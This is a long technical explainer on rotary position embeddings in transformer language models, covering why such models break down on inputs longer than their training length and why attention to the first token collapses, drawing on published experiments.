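# Why rotary position embeddings fail beyond the training length, and why attention to the first tokens is lost

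## How do rotary position embeddings work?

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) marks the order of words in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and Llama 3, Gemma and many newer models use it or a variant of it. A model with RoPE often works well on inputs up to its training length but breaks down abruptly on longer ones. Around the same point, the first token of the input loses the large share of the model's attention that it normally receives. Researchers have proposed several causes, including rotation angles that never occurred in training, the growing number of tokens that share the model's attention, and a limit built into rotation itself.

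### Tokens and attention

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The same token gets the same vector wherever it appears in the input. Raschka (2026), in *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*, compares "The red fox jumps over the gray fox" with "The gray fox jumps over the red fox". Both sentences contain the same words, and only the order shows which fox jumps.

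Tokens exchange information through the form of attention that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The model uses learned matrices to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's vector. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and divides by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The result is the attention score, which is high when the query and key are long and point in similar directions.

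The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every weight is positive and the weights for one query sum to one. The output for the token is the weighted average of all the values. An attention head performs these operations with its own matrices, and a layer runs many heads in parallel. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads per layer with d = 128.

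Models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask, which sets the score of every token after the current one to minus infinity. The softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so the hundredth token divides its attention weight among the first hundred tokens, and the ten-thousandth among the first ten thousand.

Because the attention weights must sum to one, one token can gain weight only if others lose it. A head also cannot turn off its output by giving every token a weight near zero, which is relevant to why the first token receives a large weight.

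### Position as a rotation

The dot product of a query and a key does not by itself depend on the positions of the two tokens. Vaswani and colleagues encoded position by adding a vector of sines and cosines, different for each position, to each token's vector before the first layer. RoPE instead encodes position in the queries and keys inside every attention layer.

It splits the d coordinates of a query or key into d/2 pairs. Two coordinates define an arrow in a plane, and RoPE turns that arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For rotation pair i of a token at position m, with coordinates x and y, the operation is

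(x, y) → (x cos mθᵢ − y sin mθᵢ, x sin mθᵢ + y cos mθᵢ).

Rotation changes the arrow's direction but not its length. The values do not rotate. The choice of which coordinates to pair is a convention. The code in EleutherAI's post *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) pairs neighbouring coordinates in one implementation, while another pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with one in the second half.

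The angle per token, θᵢ, is the frequency of the pair:

θᵢ = base^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.

Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each following pair turns more slowly than the one before. Pair i completes a full turn in 2π/θᵢ tokens, which is called its period. With d = 128, the periods range from about 6.3 tokens for the fastest pair to about 54,000 for the slowest.

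A larger base slows every pair except the first, and it slows the slowest pairs most. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which raises the longest period to about 2.6 million tokens. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, over an input of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair in a model with this base completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

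The choice of frequencies has less theory behind it than one might expect. Jianlin Su, *RoFormer*'s first author, had presented the method in a blog post, *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2021), which explains that the frequency formula came from the older sine-and-cosine scheme. Su also tried letting the model learn the frequencies, but they hardly changed from their starting values, so Su fixed them.

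### Why only the distance remains

Each token rotates according to its own absolute position, yet the score depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. One pair is enough to see why. Suppose that, before any rotation, the query's arrow points at angle α and the key's at angle β. The query stands at position m and the key at position n. After rotation the arrows point at α + mθ and β + nθ. The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle is

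(α + mθ) − (β + nθ) = (α − β) + (m − n)θ.

The positions m and n now appear only as their difference. If both tokens move 500 places to the right, both arrows turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change.

Su and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from the requirement that the score depend on position only through m − n and looking for an operation on two coordinates that satisfies it. Setting m equal to n shows that the product of the query's and key's lengths must be the same at every position, and they satisfied this condition by keeping each length fixed. Comparing neighbouring positions then shows that the angle must increase by the same amount with every token, so the operation is a rotation.

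The score of a whole head is the sum over its pairs. With Δ = m − n for the distance,

score(Δ) = A₀ cos(Δθ₀ + φ₀) + A₁ cos(Δθ₁ + φ₁) + … ,

with d/2 terms in all. The amplitude Aᵢ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's, divided by √d. The phase φᵢ is the angle α − β between them before rotation. Content sets the amplitudes and phases, and RoPE fixes the frequencies in advance, as *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) puts it in an analysis of image generators that use the same method. Seen as a function of distance, then, every attention score is a mixture of waves. Training can make any wave stronger or weaker and can shift it sideways, but it cannot change how fast the wave repeats.

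### A head with two pairs

The smallest useful example has four coordinates, which form two pairs. With a base of 10,000, the formula gives frequencies of 1 and 0.01 radians per token, and periods of about 6.3 and 628 tokens. Both amplitudes are set to 1 before the division by √d. In the first case, the query and key arrows start out aligned in both pairs, so both phases are zero. In the second case, different content makes the slow pair's arrows start out pointing in opposite directions, which reverses the sign of that pair's wave.

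| Distance in tokens | Fast pair | Slow pair | Sum, both pairs aligned | Sum, slow pair opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 1.540 | −0.460 |
| 10 | −0.839 | 0.995 | 0.156 | −1.834 |
| 1,000 | 0.562 | −0.839 | −0.277 | 1.401 |

The fast pair distinguishes neighbouring distances. Its contribution jumps from −0.839 at distance 10 to 0.004 at distance 11, while that of the slow pair changes by about 0.001. By a distance of 1,000 tokens, the fast pair has completed 159 full turns, and its value doesn't show whether the key is near or far. The slow pair barely turns over the first ten tokens, so small shifts in position have little effect on a preference for certain content that depends on it.

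Trained models appear to use this division of labour. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the query and key arrows in Gemma 7B and found that, on average, the slowest pairs had by far the longest ones. The exceptions included a few heads that rely on the fastest pairs and attend by position alone, for example always to the previous token.

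If the three keys in the table were the only tokens, a softmax over their scores divided by √4 = 2 would give them 53, 26 and 21 percent of the attention in the aligned case. With the slow pair opposed, they would get 25, 12 and 63 percent, so most of the attention would go to the token a thousand places back.

### The claim that scores decay with distance

The aligned column falls steadily, which matches the claim in *RoFormer* that the dot product of query and key decays as the distance between them grows. This decay suits language, since words far apart usually have less to do with each other. At distance zero, all the cosines of an aligned query and key equal one. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, their cosines diverge as the distance grows, and the positive and negative terms begin to cancel.

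The proof concerns an upper bound on the score. Treat each arrow as a complex number, and let hᵢ be the query's number in pair i times the complex conjugate of the key's, so that hᵢ holds both the amplitude (before the division by √d) and the phase. Let Sⱼ be the sum of the first j pure rotations at the distance in question, with all content removed. Summation by parts then gives

|score| ≤ (largest |hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ|) × (|S₁| + |S₂| + … ), with j running to d/2.

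The first factor depends only on content, and the second depends only on distance. Su and colleagues plotted the average of |Sⱼ|, which declines unevenly as distance grows. The plotting code in Su's blog post covers distances from 0 to 256 tokens.

An upper bound that falls with distance does not force the score to fall, and this bound is very loose. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) call it "vacuous" in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. They found numerically that its second factor exceeds d at every distance. The case that best illustrates decay is the one in which all pairs share one amplitude and one phase. The derivation appends a final zero to the list of h's, so the first factor equals the shared amplitude, and the bound exceeds d times that amplitude. But the score is a sum of d/2 cosines, which can never exceed d/2 times the amplitude,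 so the bound is at least twice the largest possible score.

The score of a query and key that start out aligned does decay with distance, though unevenly. Barbero and colleagues reproduced this decay with vectors whose entries were all ones, the usual assumption in such arguments. When they instead drew the entries at random from a normal distribution, the decay disappeared, and the expected score was zero at every distance. With such random vectors, distance changes neither the average score nor the rest of its distribution, because rotating one of them yields another with exactly the same distribution.

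They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key exists whose score is highest at that distance. Such a key can be built by choosing the phases in the cosine sum so that all the waves peak there together. The opposed column of the table is a crude example. The score for aligned vectors can also recover, at least in a toy head. At 628 tokens, both of the toy head's pairs have returned almost to their starting angles, and the sum is 1.95 out of a possible 2. In a real head with 64 pairs, the pairs will rarely all return so close to their starting angles at once.

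So RoPE permits decay but does not impose it, and whether decay occurs depends on the vectors. Su and colleagues also wrote, among their limitations, that they "have not come up with a faithful explanation" for the model's good results on long texts.

### Why people expected it to work at any length

A model's training length is the longest sequence, in tokens, on which its developers trained it. For the first LLaMA models, it was 2,048. Before RoPE, Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines over a learned vector for each position, partly because this might let a model handle sequences longer than any in training. Sines and cosines can be computed for any position, whereas a learned table has no entry for position 2,049 if training stopped at 2,048.

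RoPE gave further reason to expect models to work beyond their training length. Because the relative rotation between two tokens depends only on their distance, neighbouring tokens at positions 3,000 and 3,001 have the same relative rotation as those at positions 10 and 11, which occurs many times in training. Only tokens very far apart have unfamiliar distances, and if attention scores decay with distance, those tokens should hardly matter to each other. Chen and colleagues described what this would imply for a model trained on 2,048 tokens. Given a question at position 3,000, the model might be unable to use evidence at position 0, but it should still find evidence at position 2,900. Its performance would therefore level off rather than collapse.

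In the abstract of the October 2021 version of *RoFormer*, Su and colleagues list extension to any sequence length among the method's advantages. Their experiments provided little evidence for this. In a blog post, Su took it as a sign of good extrapolation that pre-training accuracy rose from 65.0 percent with sequences of up to 512 tokens to 66.8 percent with sequences of up to 1,536. But the model had been trained at the longer length, so this did not test it beyond its training length. On a task of matching Chinese legal cases, accuracy rose from 68.29 to 69.79 percent when the cut-off increased from 512 to 1,024 tokens, which was still within the 1,536 covered in pre-training.

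In *Train Short, Test Long* (August 2021), Press, Smith and Lewis treated extrapolation beyond the training length as an open question. They found that existing position methods did not extrapolate efficiently, and proposed replacing them with a fixed penalty on the attention score, proportional to the distance between tokens.

The optimistic argument is weak because training adjusts the amplitudes and phases of the cosine sum only to make it useful at distances that occur in training. The formula also gives scores at longer distances, but those scores were never tested during training.

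Whether a model handles longer input well also depends on the measure used. The most common is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is e raised to the average loss, where the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In one of EleutherAI's comparisons, a small model with RoPE had a loss of 2.759 and therefore a perplexity of 15.78, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among sixteen equally likely tokens. The same model with a learned position table had a perplexity of 16.59.

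A retrieval test, such as those in the RULER benchmark, checks whether a model can find a fact planted in a long input. A model can keep a low perplexity without using anything further back than the last few sentences, because they are enough to predict most words. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports that with an unsuitable base, a model's perplexity stayed low on long inputs although it could no longer retrieve information from them.

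## What happens when the input is longer than the training length?

As the input to a RoPE model grows past the training length, the model's predictions often improve slightly for a short stretch and then get much worse. Press and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2021. They trained a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters on about 103 million tokens of English Wikipedia, changing only the position method and training length between runs. They then cut held-out Wikipedia text into pieces of increasing length and computed average perplexity at each length. The RoPE models gave the following results, with the piece length in brackets.

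| Training length | Perplexity at that length | Lowest perplexity | At about twice the length | At about five times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.07 | 19.79 (712) | 21.37 (1,012) | 31.58 (2,512) |
| 1,024 | 19.33 | 19.18 (1,124) | 31.17 (2,024) | 48.31 (5,024) |
| 3,072 | 18.57 | 18.40 (3,872) | 19.50 (6,072) | 33.47 (15,072) |

The three RoPE models had their lowest perplexity 200, 100 and 800 tokens past the training length. Doubling the length raised perplexity by 5 or 6 percent in two of them and by 61 percent in the third, so RoPE does not fail at any fixed multiple of the training length. The older method of adding sines and cosines did worse, reaching a perplexity of 43.54 on pieces of 1,012 tokens with a training length of 512. ALiBi, the distance penalty that Press and colleagues proposed, kept perplexity near 18.3 even on pieces of 15,512 tokens, where the RoPE model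 reached 79.25. The longer pieces were therefore not inherently harder to predict.

Even RoPE's small initial gain may not come from using more context. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because they have little text before them. In pieces of 1,000 tokens, 10 percent of predictions have at most 100 tokens of context, compared with 5 percent in pieces of 2,000 tokens. The average therefore improves even if the model doesn't use the more distant tokens. Press and colleagues checked this for ALiBi by moving a window through the text one token at a time, so every prediction had the full context, and the gain from longer inputs disappeared. They published no such check for RoPE beyond its training length.

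The averages also understate how much the later predictions worsen. Because of the causal mask, later text cannot affect the first 1,024 predictions in a piece of 2,024 tokens. If those predictions keep their perplexity of 19.33, the remaining 1,000 must have a perplexity of about 51 to produce the average of 31.17.

### Collapse in larger models

Later models fail more severely. In *LaMPE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose from 7.13 at its training length of 4K (1K is 1,024 tokens) to more than 100 at 8K. Llama 3 8B's rose from 8.14 at its training length of 8K to 39.67 at 16K, and exceeded 100 from 24K onwards. The original LLaMA 7B, with a training length of 2K, had a perplexity above 1,000 when Chen and colleagues ran it unmodified at 8K.

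More recent models show the same pattern at greater lengths. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with a supported length of 32K tokens. At 128K, their perplexities on PG-19 were between 71 and 105. Mapping large distances back into the range covered in training lowered these to between 8.5 and 11.4, without further training.

Retrieval falls just as sharply. The RULER benchmark has 13 tasks, including finding planted facts, following chains of variable assignments and answering questions. On it, Tang and colleagues found that the chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 61 percent at 64K, 20 percent at 96K and 3 percent at 128K. The 1.7B version scored 43, 13 and 2 percent at the same lengths. Llama 3 8B scored zero at 64K, eight times its training length. Two hybrid models, in which only some layers use softmax attention, supported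 32K like the Qwen3 models and scored 9 and 6 percent at 128K.

Retrieval scores can fall even faster. In the smaller models trained by Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, 2026) and by Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, 2026), scores were at or near zero at only twice the training length. "Abrupt" therefore means that scores may collapse by the time the input is two to four times the training length, not necessarily at the first extra token.

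A model that performs better within the training length can still deteriorate more sharply beyond it. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) let training adjust the rotation frequencies. The resulting models predicted text better than ordinary RoPE models at the training length of 2,048 tokens but deteriorated more sharply on longer inputs.

### Why perplexity and retrieval can disagree

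When the input is longer than the training length, an unmodified RoPE model's perplexity rises sharply and its retrieval fails. In models modified to handle longer inputs, the two measures tend to diverge, because the modification can restore perplexity without restoring the model's ability to use distant text.

A retrieval failure may barely change perplexity. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and only 20 of them depend on a fact stated far back. A model that uses the fact gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, and a model that ignores it gives each 0.01. The second model's loss on each of these tokens is higher by ln 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.009, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.09. The second model would still fail almost completely on a retrieval test that scores only those 20 tokens.

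In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by comparing cropping with YaRN, a popular form of frequency scaling that slows some of the rotation pairs. They first cropped long inputs to the most recent tokens that fit within the training length. The model's perplexity stayed steady because the input was of normal length, but the model could not retrieve facts from the part they had cut off. They then gave a model the full input and applied YaRN. At up to twice the training length, the results closely matched those of cropping. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model failed to find facts far from the question.

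This equivalence does not hold for every model. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with YaRN scored 57 percent on RULER at 128K. Cropping the input to 32K would have removed three quarters of the text, along with about three quarters of any evenly spread facts. A score of 57 percent is hard to reach from the remaining quarter, so YaRN must have preserved some access to distant text in this model.

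A model's overall perplexity on long inputs can improve greatly while it still predicts the answers poorly. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports tests of Llama 2 7B on long arithmetic inputs. At 16K tokens, four times the training length, the unmodified model had a perplexity above 100. Position interpolation, which slows all the rotation pairs by the same factor, reduced it to 15.38. But perplexity on the answer tokens was still about 16, worse than the 10 that uniform guessing among the ten digits would have given.

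Perplexity is still useful for detecting a general breakdown, because a model that can no longer predict ordinary text will score badly.

### Three problems with long inputs

When the input is longer than the training length, the whole input is still available to the model, but some tokens are further apart than any two tokens were in training. Tokens past the training length also have more earlier tokens to attend to than any token had in training.

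A different problem arises when a system deletes the first tokens from memory while the model is generating text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every new token, so some systems keep only the most recent part. Suppose a model has a training length of 4,096 tokens and its cache holds 1,000. The system deletes the first token when the input reaches 1,001 tokens, far below the training length. From then on, no query is more than 999 tokens away from any key in the cache, so an unfamiliar distance cannot be the reason if the model breaks down. Deletion can also do harm by removing the token that serves as the model's attention sink, which earlier experiments cited by Wertheimer and colleagues indicate that models need to keep.

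Models may also use distant text poorly within the length they support. Llama 3.1 8B supports 128K tokens, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it found every passkey, a short code hidden in a long text. On a harder task, looking up the value for a given key in a long list, it got only 54.8 percent right. Remapping positions to smaller distances raised this to 92.6 percent without further training, so the model was capable of using the information but handled the original distances badly.

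Zhang and colleagues point out that long distances are rare in training. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, a distance of one token occurs 8,191 times, while a distance of 8,000 occurs only 192 times. A model can therefore have little practice even with some distances within its training length. Position in the input also matters. Tang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models give less attention to the middle of an input than to its beginning and end, which makes evidence in the middle harder to retrieve.

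### The first token and the first facts

"Losing the early tokens" can mean that the first token no longer works as an attention sink, or that the model can no longer use facts stated early in a document. The sink is usually a single token, typically a marker that opens every input and has little meaning. The early facts are in the ordinary tokens that follow it. Wertheimer and colleagues found that the attention weight on the sink in Llama 3 8B fell sharply once the input exceeded the training length of 8K tokens.

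On a long input, the start marker and the opening paragraph are almost equally far from the current token, so a model may lose both at about the same length. But it can also lose one without the other. When researchers crop the beginning of a document, the model receives a shorter input with a new first token and can predict the remaining text normally, but it no longer has the facts in the deleted part.

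The weight on the sink can fall even when retrieval succeeds, because an attention head that finds relevant information moves weight from the sink to the tokens that hold it, as Wertheimer and colleagues observed. A small weight on the first token is therefore not enough to show that a model has forgotten the start of a document, and a wrong answer about the opening paragraph is not enough to show that the attention sink has collapsed. Testing for a collapsed sink requires measuring attention weights, while testing retrieval requires asking about facts at different depths.

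### Training on longer sequences

Training on longer sequences increases the input length at which the model fails, sometimes with little compute. In *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) extended the supported length of Llama 3 8B from 8K to 80K tokens with eight hours of fine-tuning on one machine with eight GPUs. They attribute the gain mainly to 3,500 synthetic training examples written by GPT-4, and report that the model largely kept its abilities on short inputs.

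Models from 2025 onwards can support much longer inputs, but their performance still deteriorates beyond the supported length. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a 2025 model that supports 256K tokens. Without modification, it scored 75 percent on RULER at 256K, 67 percent at 512K and 27 percent at 1M. Its supported length is well above 128K, the length at which Qwen3-8B had fallen to 3 percent.

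The two models differ in size and in other aspects of their training, so their results do not isolate the effect of longer sequences. The larger model also declined more gradually, keeping about nine tenths of its score at twice the supported length and about a third at four times. Some of its errors were not caused by exceeding the limit, since it already failed a quarter of the test at 256K. But remapping the positions prevented much of the later decline, raising its score at 1M from 27 to 64 percent.

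Developers cannot keep extending the training length without using much more compute, because doubling the length of a sequence roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. Tang and colleagues add that long training texts are scarce and that fine-tuning on them often makes a model worse on short inputs.

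## Which rotation angles are new, and how do they distort attention scores?

The most common explanation for the failure is that some rotation pairs turn through angles that never occurred in training, which papers call "out of distribution". This happens because an input longer than the training length places some queries and keys further apart than any were in training. Only the slower pairs can produce many new angles, because a pair that completed a full turn during training has already covered almost every angle.

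### Counting the pairs that never complete a turn

Pair i completes a full turn in training if its period is at most the training length L:

2π · base^(2i/d) ≤ L.

Taking logarithms and solving for i gives

i ≤ (d/2) · log(L/2π) / log(base).

Because i starts at zero, the number of pairs that satisfy this is the right-hand side rounded up to a whole number. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, double that number to count coordinates instead of pairs and call the result the critical dimension. Only the coordinates before it have gone through every value of sine and cosine during training.

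For Llama 2, with d = 128, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096, the right-hand side is 45.03. So 46 pairs complete a turn and 18 do not, which makes the critical dimension 92. The slowest of the 46 has a period of 4,080 tokens, 16 fewer than the training length. For Llama 3 8B, with a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192, the right-hand side is 34.98. So 35 pairs complete a turn and 29 do not, which gives the critical dimension of 70 reported in *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

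Llama 3 has more incomplete pairs than Llama 2, even though its training sequences were twice as long, because its larger base makes nearly every pair rotate more slowly. Yet in perplexity measurements by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 at twice the training length. The number of incomplete pairs is therefore not a reliable guide to how badly a model fails, though the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the base because the two models differ in many other ways.

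The count also doesn't show how far each pair turns. Here are the angles that five of Llama 3's 29 incomplete pairs (numbered from 0) add between a query and a key at three distances.

| Pair | Period in tokens | 8,192 tokens apart | 16,384 tokens apart | 65,536 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8,200 | 359° | 718° | 2,871° |
| 40 | 22,900 | 129° | 257° | 1,030° |
| 45 | 63,900 | 46° | 92° | 369° |
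| 55 | 496,000 | 6° | 12° | 48° |
| 63 | 2,560,000 | 1.2° | 2.3° | 9.2° |

Pair 35 falls about one degree short of a full turn in training, so longer contexts add almost no new angles. Pair 45 turns at most 46 degrees in training and needs almost 64,000 tokens for a full turn, so most of its angles are new. If a query and a key start out aligned in this pair, its cosine is 1 when they are close together, 0.69 at the training length, about zero at twice that length, and −1 at four times. A match that always raised the score in training therefore lowers it by the full amplitude at 32,768 tokens.

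The slowest pair rotates only 9 degrees over 65,536 tokens. Its angles past 1.2 degrees are all new, but they are close to the old ones. This rotation changes the pair's contribution to the attention score by at most 16 percent of its amplitude, whatever its phase. Most of the potential harm therefore comes from pairs that rotate at intermediate speeds, unless the slowest pairs have very large amplitudes.

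Liu and colleagues tested whether the slow pairs cause the failure in Llama 2 7B. They capped the position index of the last 36 coordinates at 4,096, so that these coordinates could not reach an unseen angle, and left the other 92 unchanged. Attention scores then varied much less on long inputs, apart from an outlier in one head, and the model handled these inputs better. (*LM-Infinite* (2023) instead caps the distance between two tokens for all coordinate pairs.) Liu and colleagues also deleted the last 36 coordinates from the queries and keys and fine-tuned the trimmed model. It worked on inputs of more than 20,000 tokens and did far better than an untrimmed model with the same fine-tuning.

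Neither experiment fully isolates the unseen angles. The cap gives every token past position 4,096 the same index in the last 36 coordinates. Two such tokens 100 places apart then have a distance of zero in those coordinates, so the cap also alters distances that occurred in training. Fine-tuning after deleting coordinates may reorganise the model's attention, so the gain may have more than one source. Both results still point to the slow pairs. Liu and colleagues also used the critical dimension to derive a formula for how long a context a model can handle after fine-tuning with another base. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating that formula as a hard limit across models.

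### Why an unseen angle can do harm

New angles can distort attention scores because training adjusts the sum of cosines only over the arc that each pair covers, and many different sums agree on that arc but disagree beyond it. The angles are not harmful in themselves, since the cosine of 92 degrees is as well defined as the cosine of 46.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed position interpolation, produced the best-known illustration of this distortion. They used least squares to fit a sum of waves, with the 64 frequencies of LLaMA 7B, to random points at distances between 0 and 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. They report that almost every set of random points produced a similar curve.

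The curve is an illustration built from randomly generated points, with no trained queries or keys. It shows that the RoPE formula allows attention scores to stay moderate at every distance seen in training and become extremely large at longer distances.

The reason is cancellation. A sum of 64 waves can't exceed the sum of their amplitudes, so a value of 8,000 requires an average amplitude of at least 125. Waves that large can add up to about 1 only if they cancel almost perfectly, which slow waves can do because they are nearly identical over a short arc. For example, a head in Llama 3 could have pair 55 contribute +100 times its cosine and pair 63 contribute −100 times its cosine. Together they would contribute −0.5 at a distance of 8,192 tokens, which would have little effect, but −2.1 at 16,384 tokens and −31 at 65,536. With the signs reversed, a key at 65,536 tokens would instead gain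 31 points and, after the softmax, outweigh trillions of tokens with ordinary scores.

The fit does not establish whether trained models contain such balances. When Chen and colleagues repeated it with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the values outside the range could be about as small as those inside. They suggest that a similar penalty during training might reduce or remove the problem, but they knew of no model trained that way. A real head also has no single curve to fit, because every combination of query and key has its own amplitudes and phases and occurs at one distance at a time. Training has to find matrices that give useful scores for all the content and distances in the data, which leaves much less freedom than fitting 64 free coefficients to a few random points.

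Chen and colleagues support the picture with a comparison of two bounds. Let H be the largest |hᵢ|, the product of the lengths of the query's and key's arrows in one pair. Because position interpolation squeezes a long input into the trained range, it produces fractional distances such as 10.25. At a fractional distance, the score differs from a straight line drawn between the scores at the two neighbouring whole distances by at most

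d · H / (32 ln base) ≈ d · H / 295.

For an arbitrary distance, they use the bound from *RoFormer*, which is at least 2 · d · H. This is about 600 times the bound for interpolation, and they conclude that interpolation is that much more stable than extrapolation.

The first bound proves that fractional distances are safe. No score can exceed d/2 times H at any distance, and interpolation changes a score by less than one percent of that maximum. The second bound is no evidence that unseen distances are dangerous, because it is larger than any score that can occur and applies equally to distances of 5 and 5,000 tokens.

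### What heads use the fast and slow pairs for

The harm from a new angle depends on what a head uses the rotation pair for. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head and generally uses the slow ones more, but Barbero and colleagues found that its first and last layers use the fast pairs most. In the first layer, one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous token.

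Fast pairs are well suited to heads that attend to the previous token. A model can build such a head by giving all keys the same arrow and giving every query that arrow turned by one token's rotation, so that query and key point the same way when the key is one token back. In a pair that turns by one radian per token, the key two tokens back is 57 degrees out of line. In the slowest pair with a base of 10,000, a key would have to be about 10,000 tokens further back to be equally far out of line, so that pair cannot separate neighbours. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can make this attention pattern as sharp as desired, and that a head without position embeddings cannot produce it.

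By contrast, a head that matches content should give the same kind of word the same score at 50 tokens as at 5,000, and only slow pairs come close to that. One head in Gemma 7B matches both position and content. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, using fast pairs to detect that it is exactly one token back. Otherwise the head attends to the marker that opens the input, and Barbero and colleagues believe it relies on a band of slow pairs for that.

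Arrow lengths are indirect evidence because they limit what a pair can contribute but don't show what it does contribute. Barbero and colleagues only "suspect" that the slow pairs carry meaning. Later work intervened more directly. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removed one frequency at a time from the scores of heads in Qwen3-4B and measured how much the attention weights changed. Heads that tend to retrieve evidence depended mostly on low frequencies, and often hardly at all on the middle and high ones. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) found in a controlled experiment on long-distance retrieval that removing the fastest coordinates barely affected the loss, while removing the slowest raised it greatly. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) showed that controlling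 which frequencies a one-head model could use controlled its accuracy on tasks that depend on position and on tasks that depend on token identity. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) studied a Llama model and traced the directional part of previous-token heads, which distinguishes before from after, to high frequencies.

The division of labour holds across several models and methods, and it suggests which abilities unseen angles should damage. A previous-token head needs only fast pairs and a distance of one, so it should work as well at position 50,000 as at position 50. Wu and colleagues proved that over a long enough range of distances, the fast pairs' summed contribution averages close to zero, with a variance of about half the sum of the squared amplitudes. A longer input therefore does not change the contribution's typical size. The heads at risk are those that search for distant content,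 because they depend on pairs that have not completed a turn within the training length.

### The pairs just below one full turn

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) narrow the possible causes further in *HoPE*. They trained Llama-style models with 125 million parameters on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Each test input consisted of a start marker followed by one random token repeated to the end, so differences in attention scores came almost entirely from position. They averaged the scores over 5,000 inputs and split the average into each pair's contribution.

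Within the training length, the average score followed a U shape, falling with distance over nearby tokens and rising again towards the beginning of the input. A few pairs produced most of that shape. Their frequencies were all between π/L and 2π/L, where L is the training length, so each makes more than half a turn but less than a whole one in training. By this rule, they would be pairs 35 to 38 in Llama 3.

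On longer inputs, these pairs moved into the upper half of their wave, which they had not reached in training. This pushed the first layer's scores outside their normal range, and the attention patterns in later layers then became disordered. Even slower pairs contributed small, almost constant amounts to the scores, and there is no evidence in the *HoPE* experiments that they cause problems.

The constant contributions are compatible with the long arrows that Barbero and colleagues found in the slowest pairs, because the two groups measured different things. A slow pair that matches content raises some scores and lowers others, so its contributions largely cancel in an average over thousands of random tokens, even if the pair matters a great deal for content. Arrow lengths are always positive, so they cannot cancel.

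The evidence that the pairs just below one turn cause the problem is still partly indirect. The remedy proposed by Chen, Lv and colleagues stops the rotation of every pair that does not complete a turn, so it cannot separate the effect of the pairs with a U shape from that of the slower ones. Karypis and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that when training could adjust the frequencies, one pair came to dominate the effect of position, with a period about 2.2 times the training length. This held for models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and for training lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The pair lowers the attention score according to distance.

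A wave with a period of 2.2 training lengths can stay negative for at most half that period, or 1.1 training lengths. The pair can therefore lower attention scores at every distance that occurs in training, but it must start raising them soon after. Distant tokens then gain score from a component that the model learned to use to penalize them. This is consistent with the sharper deterioration of these models beyond the training length.

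### Small gaps and changed signs

The critical dimension divides the pairs into safe and unsafe ones, and two later papers refine each side of the division.

Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues (2024), in *Resonance RoPE*, point out that even a fast pair can meet new angles. The third-fastest pair of Llama 2 has a period of 8.38 tokens. It is just short of a full turn after eight tokens and past it after nine, so the angles in its second turn differ slightly from those in its first. The paper defines the feature gap of a coordinate as the smallest difference between its value at any position in training and its value at any position beyond, measured for the content that makes this difference largest. Rounding every period to a whole number, 8 in this example, makes the angles repeat exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that this reduces the gap to zero in all pairs that complete a turn.

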